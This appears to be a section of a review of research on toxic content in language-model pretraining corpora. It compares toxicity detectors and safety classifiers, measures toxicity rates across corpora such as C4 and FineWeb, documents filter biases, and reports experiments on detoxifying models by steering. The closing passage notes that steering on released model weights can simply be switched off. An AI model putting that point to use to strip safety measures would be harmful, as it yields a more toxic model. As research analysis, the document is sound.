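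| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Pornography |
| Illegal activities | A lesson in ethical hacking | A guide to financial fraud |
| Self-inflicted harm | A recovery programme | A forum that promotes anorexia |

This definition of toxic is broad enough to include a page of false health claims that contains no abuse, so rates based on these labels are not comparable with rates of hate speech.

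Mendu and colleagues tested the detectors on 491 web pages labelled by two experts and on a public OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts. The table gives each detector's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and recall (the share of toxic texts it found).

| Detector | Web pages: precision | Web pages: recall | Short texts: precision | Short texts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 80% | 51% | 82% | 55% |
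| GPT-4o with instructions | 87% | 79% | 72% | 91% |
| HarmFormer | – | – | 64% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | – | – | 56% | 81% |

Perspective missed about half of the toxic texts, partly because it was not designed to detect guides to fraud or extreme diets. GPT-4o missed fewer, but it sometimes mistook reports of hateful remarks for endorsements of them. HarmFormer, a small model that Mendu and colleagues trained on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o, makes the same mistake because it learned from GPT-4o's wrong labels as well as its correct ones.

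The instructions were much less effective with other models. Gemma 2 found only 23% of the toxic pages, and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model R1 found 3%. Auditors who use this kind of detector should therefore report both the model and the instructions.

### Two measures of ten corpora

Elazar and colleagues searched WIMBD's ten corpora for toxic text using a word list and a classifier. A document counted as toxic if it contained at least one offensive term from the list or at least one sentence that the classifier flagged. The last column below gives offensive terms per million tokens, calculated from their counts.

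| Corpus | Median length in tokens | Flagged by word list | Flagged by classifier | Offensive terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 227 | 0.01% | 5.75% | 1 |
| mC4-en | 397 | 0.15% | 6.09% | 14 |
| LAION-2B-en | 10 | 0.89% | 1.09% | 950 |
| The Stack | 430 | 1.85% | 1.16% | 59 |
| The Pile | 361 | 7.67% | 8.27% | 310 |
| RedPajama | 514 | 7.88% | 10.3% | 290 |
| OSCAR | 423 | 8.97% | 9.58% | 510 |
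| OpenWebText | 634 | 13.8% | 16.47% | 480 |
| S2ORC | 4,538 | 16.55% | 10.52% | 140 |
| peS2o | 4,582 | 17.0% | 9.56% | 140 |

WIMBD's word list matched almost nothing in C4 because C4's builders had already deleted every page that contained a word on their own list. Their list evidently lacked some offensive terms for minorities, since C4 contains about 158,000 uses of such terms from WIMBD's list but only 47 uses of that list's other offensive terms. The low rate for mC4-en suggests that its builders used a similar filter, although Elazar and colleagues describe C4 as the only one of the ten corpora with an explicit filter for toxic content.

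The classifier still flagged 5.75% of C4's pages. Elazar and colleagues suggest that these contain subtler toxicity that a word list cannot catch. Some probably do, but false alarms could produce the same figure. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless sentences, the chance that a harmless document of *n* sentences counts as toxic is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a document, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per sentence would wrongly flag 2% of ten-sentence documents and 33% of 200-sentence documents. A typical C4 page has around ten sentences, so a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per sentence could account for the whole 5.75%. Elazar and colleagues do not report an error rate for the classifier.

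Document length also explains the odd result for peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers. The word list flagged more than twice as large a share of documents in peS2o as in RedPajama. The median peS2o paper is nine times as long as the median RedPajama document, so it has many more chances to contain a listed term. Per token, offensive terms are only half as common in peS2o as in RedPajama.

The classifier's results are misleading in the same way. If sentences average 25 tokens and flagged sentences occur at random, the classifier flagged about one sentence in 1,800 in peS2o and one in 150 in C4, even though C4 has the lower share of toxic documents. These estimates are rough because real abuse tends to cluster on certain pages, but clustering alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

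Both methods flagged only about 1% of the image captions in LAION-2B-en, but it has more offensive terms per token than any of the other corpora. The share flagged is low because a ten-token caption seldom contains an offensive term. A developer can use the share of documents flagged to estimate how many pages a filter would delete, but the rate per token is a better guide to how often such terms would appear in training.

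### Audits of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made an early attempt to measure hate speech in Common Crawl. They ran three detectors on 5.8 million pages from a random 1% of the files in the late 2020 crawl. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

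The three figures agree less than they seem to. The word list flagged only pages with at least three matches. Requiring one match would have raised its figure to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. The detectors also found different kinds of page. The list mostly picked up racial slurs, while the older classifier also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages the neural classifier flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. A separate list of sexual terms matched at least once on 2.36% of the pages.

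Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
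| Toxic, any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 has about half as many toxic pages as Common Crawl, almost entirely because it has less sexual content. FineWeb also has less sexual content than Common Crawl, but more of most other harms, so its total number of toxic pages is nearly as high as Common Crawl's. Nearly all the toxic pages about self-inflicted harm concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts.

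A filtered corpus can contain more of some harms than the raw web because quality filters remove product listings and keep articles. This raises the share of pages about difficult subjects, whether they discuss a harm or promote it. Mendu and colleagues also classified the pages by subject and found that Common Crawl has more shopping sites, while C4 and FineWeb have more news, health and law.

GPT-4o probably mislabelled some topical pages as toxic. Its results on the 491 test pages imply that it wrongly labelled about 20 as toxic. If all of these were among the roughly 200 topical pages, it mislabelled about one in ten of them. At that rate, such errors would account for about 0.7 percentage points of the 2.1% of C4 reported as toxic, and 1.1 points of FineWeb's 3.9%. GPT-4o also missed about a fifth of the toxic test pages, which would make the reported rates too low, so the two kinds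 of error partly cancel out.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) argue that samples can miss rare clusters of toxic pages. They built a full-text index of 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, and searched it for slurs and other offensive terms. Exact phrase searches returned an average of 7,590 hits per term in German, 7,607 in French and 5,887 in Italian.

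These counts are probably too low. The index runs on Elasticsearch, which by default stops counting at 10,000 hits, and none of the averages exceeds that limit, even for loose searches that allow misspellings. The counts also don't show what share of documents is toxic, because one page may match several terms and many matches are harmless. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a humour wiki, a collection of sayings and a novelty mug. A search for "vaccines cause autism" in an English corpus of educational web pages returned both pages that made the claim and pages that refuted it.

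Estimating a rate does not require a full index. With correct labels, a random sample of a million pages would measure a rate of 2% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Labelling errors add much more uncertainty, and searching more pages does not reduce them. The index is more useful for finding and deleting particular pages.

### What filters remove

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without its word-list filter, which showed what the filter had removed. It deleted 8% of the documents (about 30 million) but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, since a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

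When 100,000 of the deleted pages were sorted by vocabulary into 50 groups, only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

The list also removed pages in some varieties of English more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's variety with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. The model may have classified some pages by their slang or profanity rather than their dialect, which would exaggerate the gap, but probably not enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

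Of the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. In a hand-checked sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the filter was meant to delete, but it also removed ordinary writing about gay people. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora.

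Stranisci and Hardmeier compared how seven filters affected mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 crawl, identified the people named in them and looked up their gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in the table includes people from former colonies and from some ethnic minorities in Western countries. The figures show the share of mentions each filter removed.

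| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
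| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check all removed mentions of women considerably more often than mentions of men, while Perspective showed almost no difference. Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five for Western women overall. At least part of the gap therefore comes from removing sexual content. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this is not necessarily harmful, but it still reduces the share of women in the corpus.

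The classifiers often labeled different sentences as toxic. Profanity-check, the tool that WIMBD used, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. So two corpora could lose similar amounts of text to different filters and still contain quite different toxic material.

Quality filters are no substitute for toxicity filters. Both filters raised the share of toxic sentences in the remaining text: the one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the toxic ones, and the one based on OpenWebText kept 55% and 69%. Luccioni and Viviano had found something similar with a filter that scores pages by how well a model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts them. The best-scoring third of pages had far less pornography than the worst-scoring third, but the neural classifier flagged hate speech on almost the same share of pages in both, because well-written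 hate speech can pass a test of writing quality.

### Does toxic training text produce a toxic model?

A model can only imitate what it has seen, so removing toxic text from its training data seems likely to make its output less toxic. Observing finished models does not show how large this effect is. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of risky web passages, and the models produced toxic text 76% of the time when the opening was toxic and about 10% of the time when it was safe. This shows how much the prompt matters, but the study included no model trained on cleaner data for comparison.

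Dodge and colleagues compared a model with its corpus, although they studied bias rather than toxicity. They asked a question-answering model pretrained on C4 to choose between people of two ethnicities in 294,000 questions, such as which was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers do not claim that the text caused the bias. If it did, filtering toxic pages might not help much, because the difference could come from many ordinary sentences that no toxicity detector would flag.

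Longpre and colleagues ran a more direct test by pretraining 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4. They filtered it with Perspective at five thresholds, and in one case removed the least toxic pages rather than the most toxic. The last column shows average performance on question-answering tests, relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

| Text removed from C4 | Data left | Change in question answering |
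|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text, as expected. They were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after further training on that task, which would matter for content moderation. Removing the least toxic pages instead produced the model that was best at recognising toxic text.

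Stricter filters also left less text to train on, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge may explain the lower question-answering scores. The improvement after removing the least toxic 8% suggests that the kind of text matters too, perhaps because those pages include a lot of bland filler.

Experiments with the Pile showed that a model's toxicity depends on the whole mix of training data. Removing books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2% on a combined score, while removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, increased it by 4.2%. Filtering C4 for quality also made models more likely to produce toxic text, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters keep most toxic text.

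Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should judge a corpus by the finished model, after any later steps to control its behaviour. In one such step, inference-time intervention, researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. This works best if the direction represents only toxicity. If it overlaps with the direction for something else, such as medical vocabulary, the push will damage that too.

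Li and colleagues measure this overlap by a feature's entanglement. If each feature *i* has a direction *v<sub>i</sub>* of length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Real models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with 4 dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. A pattern's direction became less entangled as the pattern became more common in the training data. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may have no distinct direction for toxicity.

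To test the idea on a real model, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and trained two models for each mixture. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations were on average about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text with 25% 4chan than with none. More importantly for steering, the classifiers were very accurate on more parts of the model.

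Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. With steering, toxicity first fell and then rose again, so the least toxic steered models were trained on some 4chan text. Li and colleagues report that this approach balanced low toxicity and general ability better than other ways of reducing toxicity, including further training.

These results don't fully support their conclusion that developers should keep toxic text in pretraining data. The experiment started from C4, which contains almost no listed offensive terms. Adding toxic text to such a clean corpus may help, but RedPajama and OpenWebText already contain hundreds of times as many of these terms per token, so adding more to them may not. The models were also small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

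Both training studies defined toxicity by Perspective's scores for insults, threats and obscenity, so neither covers instructions for causing harm. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them, and examples help it do so. A guide to fraud also teaches the model how to commit fraud, so the case for keeping it in the corpus is weaker.

Instead of filtering the corpus, developers can rely on later training or steering, but these may not remove what a model has learned. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining on non-toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, although toxic prompts could still elicit it. Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that a company can filter the output of a model it runs on its own servers, but cannot do so once others are running a model whose weights it has released. Anyone who downloaded one of Li and colleagues' steered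 models could switch the steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone.
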